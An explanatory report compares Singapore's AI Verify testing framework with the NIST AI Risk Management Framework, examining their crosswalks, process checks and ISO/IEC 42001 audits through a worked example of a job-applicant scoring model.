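# Testing frameworks and risk management frameworks for AI systems: what each assesses and how they can be combined

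## Two kinds of framework and the questions they answer

A testing framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of criteria, with ways of checking them, for assessing an AI system and the practices around it. A risk management framework is a structured way for an organisation to identify, judge, reduce and monitor risks over a system's whole life. Singapore's AI Verify, first released in 2022, is a testing framework. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Companies use both kinds to show that they handle AI responsibly, and the two overlap a good deal. But organisations learn different things from each, and they can test a system thoroughly without managing its risks, or the reverse.

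Suppose a software company builds a model that scores job applications and tests it on several thousand past applications for office jobs. The scores agree well with the judgement of experienced recruiters, small changes of wording barely move them, and the error rates for men and women are about equal, so the model passes every test the company set. A logistics firm then buys the model to screen applications for warehouse work and has it reject the lowest-scoring half before anyone reads them. Among the office applicants, a two-year gap in employment was rare and usually went with a poor rating from the recruiters. Among warehouse applicants, such gaps are common and mostly reflect seasonal work or caring for a relative. The model therefore rejects many suitable people, even though the original test results are still correct.

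Now suppose the logistics firm follows procedure carefully. It has a risk committee, an executive accountable for the model, and a register that lists "unfair rejection" as a medium risk, with the supplier's test report as the safeguard. The committee reviews the entry every quarter. But nobody has run the model on warehouse applications and checked the results, so the "medium" rating is not based on any measurement of unfair rejection.

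NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) warns about both testing and risk registers. Risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use, and a firm that deploys someone else's model may not recognise that its own use carries risks the developer did not see. If an organisation cannot measure a risk in its register, that is not evidence that the risk is low or high.

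### The basic terms

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but does not specify how to combine them. A common practice is to multiply the two when both are numbers, and otherwise to place them on a grid running from low to high.

Under this definition, a test result alone is not an estimate of risk. Suppose a test finds that the recruitment model wrongly rejects 1 in 100 suitable applicants. That is about 5 people a year at a firm with 500 suitable applicants, and about 5,000 at an agency with 500,000. The harm to each person depends on whether they can appeal and whether other local employers use the same model. The test measures only the error rate, so the rest of the estimate has to come from knowledge of how the model is used. That rate applies only if the new applicants resemble the ones in the test.

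People use the terms "test", "verification" and "validation" loosely, so this section defines them. A technical test measures how a model or system behaves when run on chosen inputs. Verification checks a system against its written specification. If the specification requires that changing an applicant's name must not change the score, verification determines whether the score stays the same. Validation confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets "the requirements for a specific intended use or application", in the wording NIST takes from the international quality standard ISO 9000. The recruitment model could pass verification at the software company and fail validation at the logistics firm with no change to its code. NIST groups all these activities under the abbreviation TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It says that, ideally, the people who verify and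 validate a system are different from those who test and evaluate it.

An audit is a systematic examination, by someone independent of the work, of whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria. Auditors may run their own tests, but they often work from records. Assurance is justified confidence, given to someone else, that a system has the properties its maker claims. Even good testing gives outsiders no assurance if the developer keeps the report private.

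The lifecycle runs from planning and design through data collection, model building, deployment, operation and monitoring to retirement. Useful checks differ by stage. At the design stage, NIST focuses TEVV on the assumptions behind the system and its data. During development the focus is the model, and at deployment it is the whole system as people will use it, including whether it fits with existing systems and complies with the law. During operation, the work consists of monitoring, recalibration and incident tracking.

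Three more terms are specific to risk management. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a rule that a person must read every application before the firm rejects it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation or regulator is willing to accept for a given purpose.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

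NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and standards, released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023. Congress had directed the agency to produce the framework through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations, according to the framework's overview. Use is voluntary, and NIST wrote the framework for organisations of any size in any sector.

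The core of the AI Risk Management Framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a sentence or two describing an outcome for the organisation to reach.

Govern concerns the organisation more than any one system. It covers policies, training, lines of responsibility, an inventory of the AI systems in use, and procedures for suppliers' software and for retiring systems safely. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes among its outcomes that executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST applies Govern throughout the other three functions, not only as a first step.

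Map establishes the context of a particular system: what it is for, who will use it, which laws apply, whom it could affect, and how likely and how large each effect is. By the end, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. This stage was the logistics firm's best chance to notice that warehouse applicants differ from office applicants.

In Measure, an organisation applies methods and metrics to the risks identified in Map, starting with the most significant. This includes evaluating the system for what NIST calls the characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. The organisation also tracks risks over time and checks how well the metrics work. It is supposed to document any risks that it cannot measure or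 chooses not to.

The organisation makes its decisions under Manage. It determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. It ranks the risks, then reduces, transfers, avoids or accepts each serious one. It records the residual risk for customers and users, keeps the means to switch the system off, and monitors it after release.

NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then move to Map, but it does not require that order. It also lets organisations select only some of the subcategories, and states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". This flexibility makes the framework usable for a small firm as well as a large bank. It also means that two organisations can truthfully report that they follow the framework while doing very different things, so a reader learns little about any particular system from the statement "we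 use the NIST framework".

Version 1.0 was still the current text in early December 2026, but it may soon be replaced. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave NIST the task of removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Slides by NIST (2026) from March list the revision among the agency's tasks under the plan, and the main web page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, says version 1.0 "is being revised". The instruction doesn't call for changes to the four functions, so the outline above may well still apply after the revision. Some details will probably change, such as the third category under Govern, which covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. NIST has also published a companion profile on generative AI, in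 July 2024, and a concept note for another on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

### AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Personal Data Protection Commission launched AI Verify on 25 May 2022 as a pilot for companies in Singapore and abroad. They had consulted firms including DBS Bank, Singapore Airlines, Google and Microsoft. The framework and its software became open source in June 2023, and the AI Verify Foundation now manages their development.

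At first the software handled only models that sort cases into classes or predict a number, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes in *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework …*. That limit is out of date, because on 29 May 2025 the AI Verify Foundation released a version of the framework that also addresses the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

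AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* is based on 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. For each principle, it sets out desired outcomes, the processes that should lead to them, and the evidence that would show an organisation has followed those processes. A testable criterion is an outcome stated so that evidence can show whether an organisation has reached it.

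The checks are either process checks or technical tests. A process check establishes, usually from documents, that an organisation has carried out a stated practice, such as having a written policy on what to tell consumers about its AI. The current framework has 106 process checks, including 17 for safety, 15 for transparency, 14 each for security and accountability, and one for explainability. For technical tests, the foundation supplies separate software, which a company might use to compare a model's error rates across groups of people or to see which features of an application drive the score.

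A company can carry out the whole AI Verify assessment itself, on its own premises, or bring in a third party. Either way, it receives no pass or fail mark. IMDA and its partner chose not to set ethical standards or thresholds. FPF reports that they opened the software to everyone in the hope that testers around the world would settle on workable standards for each industry and use. A company that has completed AI Verify has therefore documented its practices and perhaps tested its model, but readers of the report have to judge whether the results are good enough.

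### The two side by side

In October 2023 IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk, a table showing which items in one framework correspond to which items in the other. According to FPF, the items do not match one to one because NIST's framework is for managing risk in the development and use of AI, while AI Verify is for assessing how a system performs and the practices surrounding it.

| | Testing framework (AI Verify) | Risk management framework (NIST) |
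|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | One AI system and the practices around it | The risks from an organisation's AI systems, and the organisation's way of handling them |
| Question asked | Does the evidence show that the system and the practices meet the stated criteria? | What could go wrong in this use, how much does it matter, and what should we do about it? |
| Time covered | The system and its records as they stand at the assessment | The whole lifecycle, from planning to retirement |
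| Who acts | Developers or owners of the application, compliance teams, outside auditors | Everyone with an active part in the lifecycle, up to senior leadership |
| Output | Completed checks with their evidence, test results and a summary report | Decisions to proceed, change or stop; controls; a record of residual risk; plans for monitoring |
| Who decides what is acceptable | The company or the reader of the report; the framework has no pass mark | The organisation, within the law and the rules of its sector |

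As the last row shows, neither document sets a general threshold for how safe, accurate or fair a system must be. NIST does expect an organisation following its framework to determine and document its own risk tolerance, then demonstrate that the system's residual risk stays within it. NIST also comes close to setting a fixed limit for extreme cases. It says development and deployment should cease where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk.

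The two frameworks overlap more than the table shows. AI Verify includes a fair amount of risk management. Its safety principle has more process checks than any other, and under it a company shows that it has assessed its system's risks and has identified and mitigated the known ones. NIST calls for testing before deployment and regularly during operation, and Measure, with 22 subcategories, is the largest of its framework's four functions. But the framework comes with no technical toolkit, as FPF observes, so an organisation that reaches Measure has to find testing methods elsewhere, for example in AI Verify's software.

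NIST has since begun to write testing guidance too. In August 2026 it released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, and it took comments until 6 October (NIST, 2026). *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the framework as a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations that suit their own objectives. Testing and risk management are different kinds of work, but a single agency can publish guidance on both.

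A regulator can also cover testing and risk management in one document. In 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The framework has 16 components (OCC, 2026). Testing is the thirteenth, after risk classification, data governance and performance monitoring, and shortly before internal audit.

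## Evidence from the texts: how the two frameworks map onto each other

NIST and IMDA have twice compared their frameworks entry by entry, producing crosswalks that show in detail what the two have in common. The first, NIST (2023), is dated 12 October and covers the AI Risk Management Framework. The second, NIST (2025), is dated May and covers the companion document on generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology. In the generative AI profile, NIST suggests 212 actions, most of them more specific than the outcomes in the framework itself. NIST's web page *Crosswalk Documents* lists NIST as the provider of the 2023 crosswalk and IMDA as the provider of the 2025 one.

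### How to read a crosswalk

According to FPF, IMDA and NIST compared the frameworks down to individual items for the 2023 crosswalk. They matched each category of NIST's framework with the AI Verify items on the same subject, listing those items by number. They did this by reading the texts and using judgement, without running a model or inspecting a company, so the crosswalk is evidence only about the two texts.

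A typical row of the 2025 crosswalk has "MS-2.11-002" on the left and "Fairness 7.2.1" on the right. The left-hand code refers to the second suggested action under subcategory 2.11 of Measure. Other codes in that column begin with GV, MP or MG, for Govern, Map and Manage. On the right, 7 is the AI Verify principle, 7.2 is a desired outcome under it, and 7.2.1 is a process for reaching that outcome. The table contains only these codes, so a reader needs both source documents to interpret it.

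Neither crosswalk has a column for how the paired entries are related. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for such mappings in cybersecurity and privacy, which they expect to suit other subjects too. They describe several styles of mapping. A "concept crosswalk" records only that two entries are related. A supportive mapping also records whether one entry helps to achieve the other, and whether it is an optional example, an essential part or a prerequisite. A mapping based on set theory records whether one entry equals, contains or partly overlaps with the other.

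Both AI Verify crosswalks use the simplest form of mapping, which leaves the relationship between entries open. Scarfone and colleagues recommend this form for pointing people to further information or when resources are limited, but warn that users still have to read both documents to understand the relationship. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, has a more informative mapping of the Profile. It pairs GV-1.1-001, on complying with applicable laws, with one of its own controls, and gives the relationship as "Intersects With" and the strength as 5. In the set-theory style of mapping, "intersects" means that each entry includes something the other lacks.

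### Why one entry matches many

NIST arranges its framework by activity, while IMDA arranges AI Verify by the qualities a system should have. A company deals with fairness when it writes policies, works out who could be harmed, measures error rates and decides whether to release a system. An item about fairness can therefore belong under all four of NIST's functions, and a single NIST outcome can draw on many AI Verify principles.

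The 2023 crosswalk is especially broad, with only 19 rows, one for each category in NIST's framework. The row for Measure 2, on evaluating systems for trustworthy characteristics, includes items from all 11 AI Verify principles. FPF points out that Accountability 9.1.1, for example, appears under both Govern 4 and Govern 5. Some cells cite whole sections, such as "Fairness 7.1 - 7.9", meaning every process in the section is relevant. A company can learn from such a row that fairness matters to Govern 4, but not which document would satisfy which outcome.

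The 2025 crosswalk is much more fine-grained. Of its 212 rows, 160 cite a single AI Verify item, and none cites more than four. But the same items recur across rows. Accountability 9.10.1, on getting feedback from people outside the development team, appears in 19 rows, more than any other item. Those rows include actions as different as checking that user instructions are adequate, developing metrics for feedback exercises and keeping up with new measurement techniques.

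Readers also have to match each crosswalk to the right edition of AI Verify, because IMDA has renumbered the items. Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex* (2024) gives the older wording of Reproducibility 3.2.1, which was to verify the quality of the data used in the system. In the current edition, *AI Verify Testing Framework for Traditional and Generative AI* (IMDA and AI Verify Foundation, 2025), item 3.2.1 is about logging which data a company used to train each version of a model, and data quality is now at 8.1.1. A company that combined the 2023 crosswalk with the 2025 edition could file a log of its training data as evidence of data quality.

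The 2023 crosswalk also cites a twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations", which the 2025 edition does not have. The same heading appears in AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) to the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard. Safety 4.1.1 is under Govern 1 in the 2023 crosswalk but only under Measure in the 2025 one. The two items cannot be the same, because the current 4.1.1 applies only to generative AI, which the 2023 edition did not cover. The different placement therefore doesn't mean that testing has moved from one function to another.

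### Three rows followed to their sources

GV-1.3-002 concerns whether a system is ready for release. NIST suggests that an organisation "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them as part of its go or no-go decision. The crosswalk pairs this action with two AI Verify items. Under Safety 4.3.1, a company documents the system's intended uses, limitations and safeguards, and has a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable. It brings this documentation to a review before release. Under Security 5.12.1, it considers and manages the risks of model updates.

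All three entries concern decisions about acceptable risk, so the pairing is reasonable. But a company can complete both AI Verify items without setting a minimum score. The closest match to NIST's threshold is in Safety 4.1.1, which the crosswalk does not cite in this row. There, the company has relevant staff "determine if the test scores are acceptable for the use case". Even so, staff could see the scores before deciding what counts as acceptable, whereas NIST calls for a minimum threshold as part of the approval process.

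NIST's MS-2.11-002 covers fairness and corresponds to AI Verify's Fairness 7.2.1. NIST suggests measuring generative AI "system performance across demographic groups and subgroups", running field tests with members of different groups, and using standard fairness metrics when the system contributes to a decision whose outcome is a category or a number. Under 7.2.1, a company prepares prompts "that can solicit possible harms including toxic output against individuals or groups". It then benchmarks the model by scoring it on a fixed set of inputs, and red-teams it by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

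These two entries can lead to different tests. Suppose the software company from the earlier example replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads job applications. The new model might do well on prompts designed to provoke insults about groups, yet rate women lower than equally qualified men. A company following NIST's action would compare the ratings given to each group. AI Verify has an item for comparing error rates between groups, Fairness 7.1.1, but IMDA labels it for traditional AI only, and the 2025 crosswalk does not include it.

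In MS-2.8-002, AI Verify is more demanding than NIST. NIST's action is only to "document the instructions given to data annotators or AI red-teamers". One of the two items paired with it is Safety 4.1.1, under which a company documents the instructions to red-teamers, runs the red-teaming and benchmarks, and has staff judge the scores. Completing 4.1.1 therefore covers the red-teaming half of NIST's action, but a company can carry out NIST's action without having run any test.

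### Where the tests appear

The 2023 crosswalk left out AI Verify's technical tests. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the software at the time had tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. The crosswalk matched equivalent items, and NIST's framework has no testing toolkit to match with these tests. However, FPF notes that the tests can still help organisations reach NIST's outcomes. For example, under Measure 2.9, NIST suggests explaining a system by methods such as feature importance, and AI Verify's explainability test provides that kind of information. A supportive mapping could therefore have included the tests.

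By 2025 IMDA had given technical tests item numbers alongside the process checks, and NIST had written actions in the Profile that explicitly call for benchmarks and red-teaming. The second crosswalk does include technical tests, all of them under Measure:

| NIST function | Rows in the 2025 crosswalk | Rows citing a technical test |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 0 |
| Map | 39 | 0 |
| Measure | 72 | 11 |
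| Manage | 43 | 0 |
| Total | 212 | 11 |

Safety 4.1.1 appears in nine rows and Fairness 7.2.1 in two. Robustness 6.1.1, which covers how well a model performs on noisy inputs, appears once, in a row that also includes Safety 4.1.1.

Most of the other 201 rows concern what an organisation does before and after a test. Under Govern, the company would set minimum thresholds for the language model that reads job applications. Under Map, it would check that its benchmarks represent the people who will apply, and it would reassess the risks if a customer wanted to use the model in a new field, such as warehouse work. Under Measure, it would run the tests and give the results to those who approve releases. Under Manage, it would compare the model's output with its risk tolerance and keep criteria for switching the model off. The test is one input to this process, and the company needs the other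 steps to choose a suitable test and act on the result.

The figure of 11 rows depends on IMDA's labels, and NIST also calls for tests in other places. Under Map, MP-5.1-005 calls for red-teaming or similar exercises to find unforeseen failures. The crosswalk pairs it with Safety 4.3.1, a process check that includes red-teaming but takes internal documentation as evidence. MS-4.2-001 calls for adversarial testing "at a regular cadence". Its counterpart, Security 5.9.1, calls for releasing systems "only after subjecting them to appropriate and effective security checks and evaluation", which a company could do once. Two of the nine rows for Safety 4.1.1 involve no new test, since one is about documenting instructions and another is about sharing results.

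The totals also do not measure importance. NIST focused the Profile on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracking where a piece of content came from), which accounts for many of the actions. A profile for medical diagnosis would probably divide its rows among the functions differently.

### How much of AI Verify is testing

The 2025 edition of AI Verify has 112 items. IMDA labels five of them "technical testing", and the remaining 107 are process checks. (The foundation's website gives 106 process checks and divides them slightly differently among the principles.)

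| Item | What the company tests | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability 2.1.1 | How much each input feature contributes to the output | Traditional |
| Safety 4.1.1 | Harmful output, by benchmarks and red-teaming | Generative |
| Robustness 6.1.1 | Performance with and without noise in the inputs | Both |
| Fairness 7.1.1 | Differences in error rates between groups | Traditional |
| Fairness 7.2.1 | Harmful output directed at individuals or groups | Generative |

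Only three technical tests apply to any one type of system. How a company computes the scores is separate from the tests' place in the framework.

Counting items understates the testing somewhat. Red-teaming a chatbot and telling customers that a product contains AI each count as one item, but red-teaming can take far more work. Some process checks also require someone to run the system. For 22 of them, the form of evidence is "internal documentation of physical testing". One of these is Reproducibility 3.12.1, in which a company that has bought a model assembles its own test set and checks the supplier's claims about accuracy. The logistics firm that bought the recruitment model could have discovered its problem this way, with a test set of warehouse applications.

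Even so, AI Verify mainly assesses how an organisation works. The AI Verify Foundation describes the framework as "complemented by technical testing". In the name "testing framework", "testing" means checking against stated criteria, most of which concern policies, records, responsibilities and monitoring. NIST's outcomes are largely of the same kind, so most pairs in the 2025 crosswalk match one management practice with another. This helps explain why the two frameworks map onto each other so readily. A company that reports having completed AI Verify may have tested its model very little, so a customer who wants to know how the model behaves should ask for the results of the technical tests.

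### Whether meeting one framework meets the other

Some of the organisations involved have made strong claims for the 2023 crosswalk. IMDA announced that the two frameworks "are aligned". The AI Verify Foundation said that companies could use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both, and FPF described the crosswalk as a guide to meeting the criteria of one framework by adopting the other. NIST is more cautious, stating on its page of crosswalks that a listing does not imply "that either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other".

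The best evidence for the strong claim is that each of the Profile's 212 actions is paired with at least one AI Verify item. Some pairs match very closely, partly because the 2025 edition of AI Verify came out ten months after the Profile and repeats some of NIST's wording. NIST's action to evaluate performance "in real-world scenarios", MS-4.2-002, appears almost word for word in Robustness 6.7.1. The outcome for Safety 4.10, on the scientific quality of testing, is nearly identical to NIST's subcategory Map 2.3. A company that fully carries out these AI Verify items has done most of what NIST suggests on the same points.

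The claim is much weaker for other rows. The row on release thresholds pairs a requirement to set a minimum with items that do not contain one, and the row on fairness pairs a comparison between groups with a search for toxic output. Nineteen rows cite Accountability 9.10.1, which covers collecting outside feedback. A company answers each AI Verify item with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. One truthful "Yes" to this item does not show that the company has carried out 19 different actions.

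In the other direction, the 2025 crosswalk cites only 58 of AI Verify's 112 items. The 54 it omits include all 12 on reproducibility, such as keeping version histories and logging a model's inputs and outputs. A company could carry out every action in the Profile and still have gaps in those records. The omissions are partly due to the Profile's scope, since NIST wrote it as a supplement to the main framework. The 2023 crosswalk cites reproducibility items in 11 of its 19 rows, although the reproducibility heading also covered data quality then.

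Whether to include a pair can also be a matter of judgement. NIST's action MS-2.3-002 is to evaluate claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods. Reproducibility 3.12.1, on checking a supplier's accuracy claims, would be an obvious match, but the crosswalk cites only Safety 4.1.1. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record the strongest direct relationships and leave out weak ones, so gaps are normal, and a company cannot take a missing pair as proof that two items are unrelated.

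AI Verify has no pass mark, and no action in the Profile applies to everyone, so neither framework has a fixed standard for "meeting" it. Even if each pair of entries had identical wording, one company might answer "Yes" after a week of careful tests and another after an afternoon. A crosswalk cannot show whether either company has done enough, because that depends on the evidence behind the answer.

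A company can still save work by using a crosswalk to find documents that it can use for both frameworks. For example, Security 5.2.1 in AI Verify calls for a security risk assessment, and IMDA and AI Verify Foundation list NIST's framework among the useful references for it. A company that has already done this assessment with NIST's framework can submit it as evidence for 5.2.1. For every other pair of entries, the company would need to compare the full wording of both and add whatever its existing documents lack, such as a minimum score for release.

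## Evidence from documents: what process checks establish

A company answers 107 of the 112 items in the current edition of AI Verify by pointing to documents. The value of an answer depends on what the documents contain, which AI Verify mostly leaves to the company.

### Anatomy of a process check

Safety 4.7.1, on residual risk, is a typical process check in the *AI Verify Testing Framework for Traditional and Generative AI*. Its outcome is that the company identifies and tracks the risks it cannot measure or mitigate, and assesses its tolerance for them. The process is to document the residual risk assessment and the reasons for the level the company tolerates. Where no good metric exists, the company tracks the risk in another way, such as a risk reporting matrix, warnings to the people affected or regular status reviews. The evidence is internal documentation of the tracking and the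 reasons.

Besides its "Yes", "No" or "N/A", the company gives a written elaboration only "if necessary".

The logistics firm from the earlier example has a risk of this kind. It never hires the people its model rejects, so it cannot find out how well they would have done the job. Here are two sets of documents that the firm might file under 4.7.1:

| Part of the check | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
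|---|---|---|
| What the firm cannot measure | A register entry: "Unfair rejection: medium" | A memo explaining that the firm never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so it cannot calculate the true error rate |
| Tracking | "Reviewed quarterly", with the same entry every quarter | Each month, recruiters read 200 randomly chosen rejected applications without seeing the scores, and count the people they would have interviewed |
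| Tolerance and reasons | "Within risk appetite" | A limit of 10 in 200, with the reasons for it and the name of the executive who set it before the first count |
| Mitigation | No entry | Minutes of the meeting at which the count had reached 17 and the firm stopped automatic rejection |

The firm could answer "Yes" with either set of evidence. But an outsider can check the strong set by giving the same 200 applications to other recruiters or by asking the executive why the limit is 10. The weak set contains almost no claims that could turn out to be wrong.

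Even the strong evidence is incomplete, because the recruiters' opinion of an application is only a substitute for how the person would have performed. The memo at least makes that clear. A reader who sees only the completed checklist can't tell the two cases apart, so they need the elaboration and preferably the documents. The elaboration matters even more for "N/A", because the firm might choose that answer if it believes the supplier has already dealt with the risk, and the reader would have no other way of knowing.

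### Audits under ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can complete AI Verify without any outsider looking at their documents. A company can instead pay an independent certifier to audit its AI management system (the policies, roles and procedures that govern its work on AI) against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. DQS, a certifier, describes it as the first certifiable standard for AI management systems. The standard's controls cover subjects such as AI policy, data, impact assessments and suppliers.

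The audit has two stages. LRQA, another certifier, says that in Stage 1 of a management-system audit the assessor reviews whether the system meets the criteria and covers the activities in the audit's scope, then interviews senior managers. In Stage 2 the auditors examine whether the system works in practice. At the software company, they might pick a few models from its inventory, ask for their impact assessments and interview the people who signed them. The company keeps its certificate through periodic surveillance audits by the certifier.

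Auditors see only part of an organisation. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the general rules for certifiers of management systems, notes that any audit relies on sampling and is therefore "not a guarantee of 100 % conformity with requirements". In an example by DQS for an information security certificate, a company has 12 regional support centres and the auditors visit four, the square root of 12 rounded up. If one centre ignores the procedures and the auditors choose at random, they have a one in three chance of visiting it.

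Similar arithmetic applies to AI systems. Suppose a company has 40 of them, and four lack the impact assessment that its own procedure requires. An auditor who opens five files at random has about a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four. Auditors often choose sites with known problems or higher risks, which improves their chances of finding faults, but mainly those that someone already suspects.

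Under ISO's rules, auditors classify a failure, or nonconformity, as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can add up to a major one, so one missing impact assessment might be minor and four might be major. This is sensible for judging an organisation, but it has little to do with the harm a particular model could cause. A single missing assessment might be classified as minor even if it was for a model that rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications.

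### What a certificate leaves open

According to ISO, certification independently demonstrates that a management system conforms to the requirements, is effectively implemented and can consistently achieve "its stated policy and objectives". Each company writes its own policy and objectives, so two certified companies may aim for quite different error rates.

A certificate also has a scope. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample statement covering the management system for a company's role as a provider of AI services and products. If the software company held a certificate with that scope, it would be evidence about how the company works as a supplier, but it would not cover the logistics firm's use of the model.

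The rules for certifiers also separate the organisation from its products in other ways. An earlier edition, quoted by Vianna in the quality-management forum post *CB Registration Marks*, barred companies from using the certification mark in any way that readers might take as "denoting product conformity". ISO/IEC 42006, a newer standard for certifiers of AI management systems, calls for insurance or a similar arrangement to cover liability, which a note to the clause specifies "is not product liability". ISO (2025) adds that certifiers can build ISO/IEC 42006 into broader schemes for AI products, which fall under ISO/IEC 17065. A buyer who wants assurance about one system should look for such a scheme or for test results.

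Certifiers may also lack independence, because the company under audit pays for the audit. ISO acknowledges this as a potential threat to impartiality, and much of the rulebook for certifiers is meant to contain it. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of the rules. Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out a client's internal audits under another name. Each auditor needs some skill in AI, and the team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system.

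The form is a set of process checks. For each rule, the certifier lists the document that addresses it, and the form has a column for "Yes" or "No" and another for the board's comments. A customer who relies on a certificate therefore relies on an auditor who sampled the company's records and an accreditation board that began by reading the auditor's records.

### One assessment for two frameworks

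A company can reuse some of its ISO/IEC 42001 documents for AI Verify. Section A.5 of the standard's controls covers having an impact assessment process, documenting the results, and considering effects on individuals, groups and society. The AI Verify Foundation matched A.5 to Safety 4.1.1 and 4.3.1, and to an item on societal and environmental well-being.

Those numbers date from 2024, and Safety 4.1.1 now covers benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI. In the current edition, Safety 4.2.1 looks like a closer match. It has a company assess how much a system matters to the people it affects, using up to eight dimensions that include the probability and severity of harm, the extent of human involvement and the number of people affected. The company then submits the assessment to those accountable for the system.

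The software company could write one impact assessment for its recruitment model and use it for both AI Verify and the ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The assessment would be the main evidence for the AI Verify item, while the auditor would use it as one of many files to judge whether the company carries out such assessments routinely.

### Turning a risk framework into controls

NIST's outcomes are too general for an auditor to check directly. Govern 1.1, for example, is the outcome that an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI. NIST has mapped this outcome to several parts of ISO/IEC 42001, including those on AI policy and objectives, but an auditor would still have to decide what counts as "understanding" the law.

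US financial firms now have a more detailed version. A partnership led by the US Treasury finished it in February 2026, according to Braswell's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as an adaptation of NIST's framework to the operations, regulation and consumer protection duties of financial services. More than 100 financial institutions took part, and the partnership calls the framework "industry-led" (quoted in Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*). Banks therefore helped write the criteria they will use to assess themselves.

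KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains how the FS AI RMF works. The Cyber Risk Institute, a not-for-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes the framework, and KPMG contributed to it. The framework keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds 230 control objectives below them. Each objective describes a policy, process or step for reducing a risk. The Govern function has 81 objectives, Map has 47, Measure has 59 and Manage has 43.

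Under GV-1.1.1, the first control objective of Govern 1.1, a bank identifies and monitors the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply to its AI, works them into its policies and operations, and verifies that it still complies as they change. These activities leave records, so an auditor could ask for the list of laws, the date of the latest addition and the policy that the bank changed as a result. A companion guide gives five sample controls for each objective, with examples of evidence that they are effective.

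The number of objectives a bank must consider depends on a questionnaire about its use of AI, which places it in one of four stages. Only 21 of the 230 objectives apply at the "initial" stage, where AI plays no part in critical functions, while all 230 apply at the "embedded" stage. This spares small banks unnecessary work, but a bank that understates its use of AI could drop as many as 209 objectives before anyone examines its controls.

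KPMG also points out that the framework is not itself a risk assessment. A bank could have evidence for every objective and still need to work out how much harm its credit model might do.

### What documents can show that tests cannot

Test runs cannot show who at the logistics firm agreed to let the model reject people without anyone reading their applications. Accountability concerns people and their decisions, so the evidence for it is in signed assessments, minutes and job descriptions. Under Safety 4.2.1, a company documents its reasons partly so that regulators and auditors can see that humans took responsibility for the risks.

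Documents can also show where training data came from and whether a company had permission to use it. Two models can get identical test scores even if only one was trained on data its developer had permission to use. A test might occasionally expose a passage that a model has memorised, but the permission is recorded in a contract or a consent form. Under AI Verify, companies record the source data for each version of a model and assess the integrity of datasets they acquire from others.

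Tests before release can measure how often a model fails, but they provide little evidence of what the company will do next. Under Safety 4.5.2, the company has a plan for incidents, a fallback if a supplier's system fails, and contracts that specify who is liable. Under Transparency 1.6.1, it gives outsiders a way to report harm and protects whistleblowers.

AI Verify also checks consultation through documents, although its item on this is rather thin. Under Transparency 1.1.5, a company consults end users early in development "to communicate how the technology is used and how it will be deployed". The evidence is a record of communication, which could be a one-way announcement. Recruiters are also arguably the end users of the recruitment model, so the firm might complete the item without hearing from any applicants.

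A system that a company decides not to release has no users and no results from the field, and the only record of it is often a paragraph in meeting minutes. That paragraph can be good evidence that the approval process works, especially if it gives the reason for the decision. If a committee has approved all 40 proposals it received, the proposals may all have been good, or the committee may approve whatever it receives.

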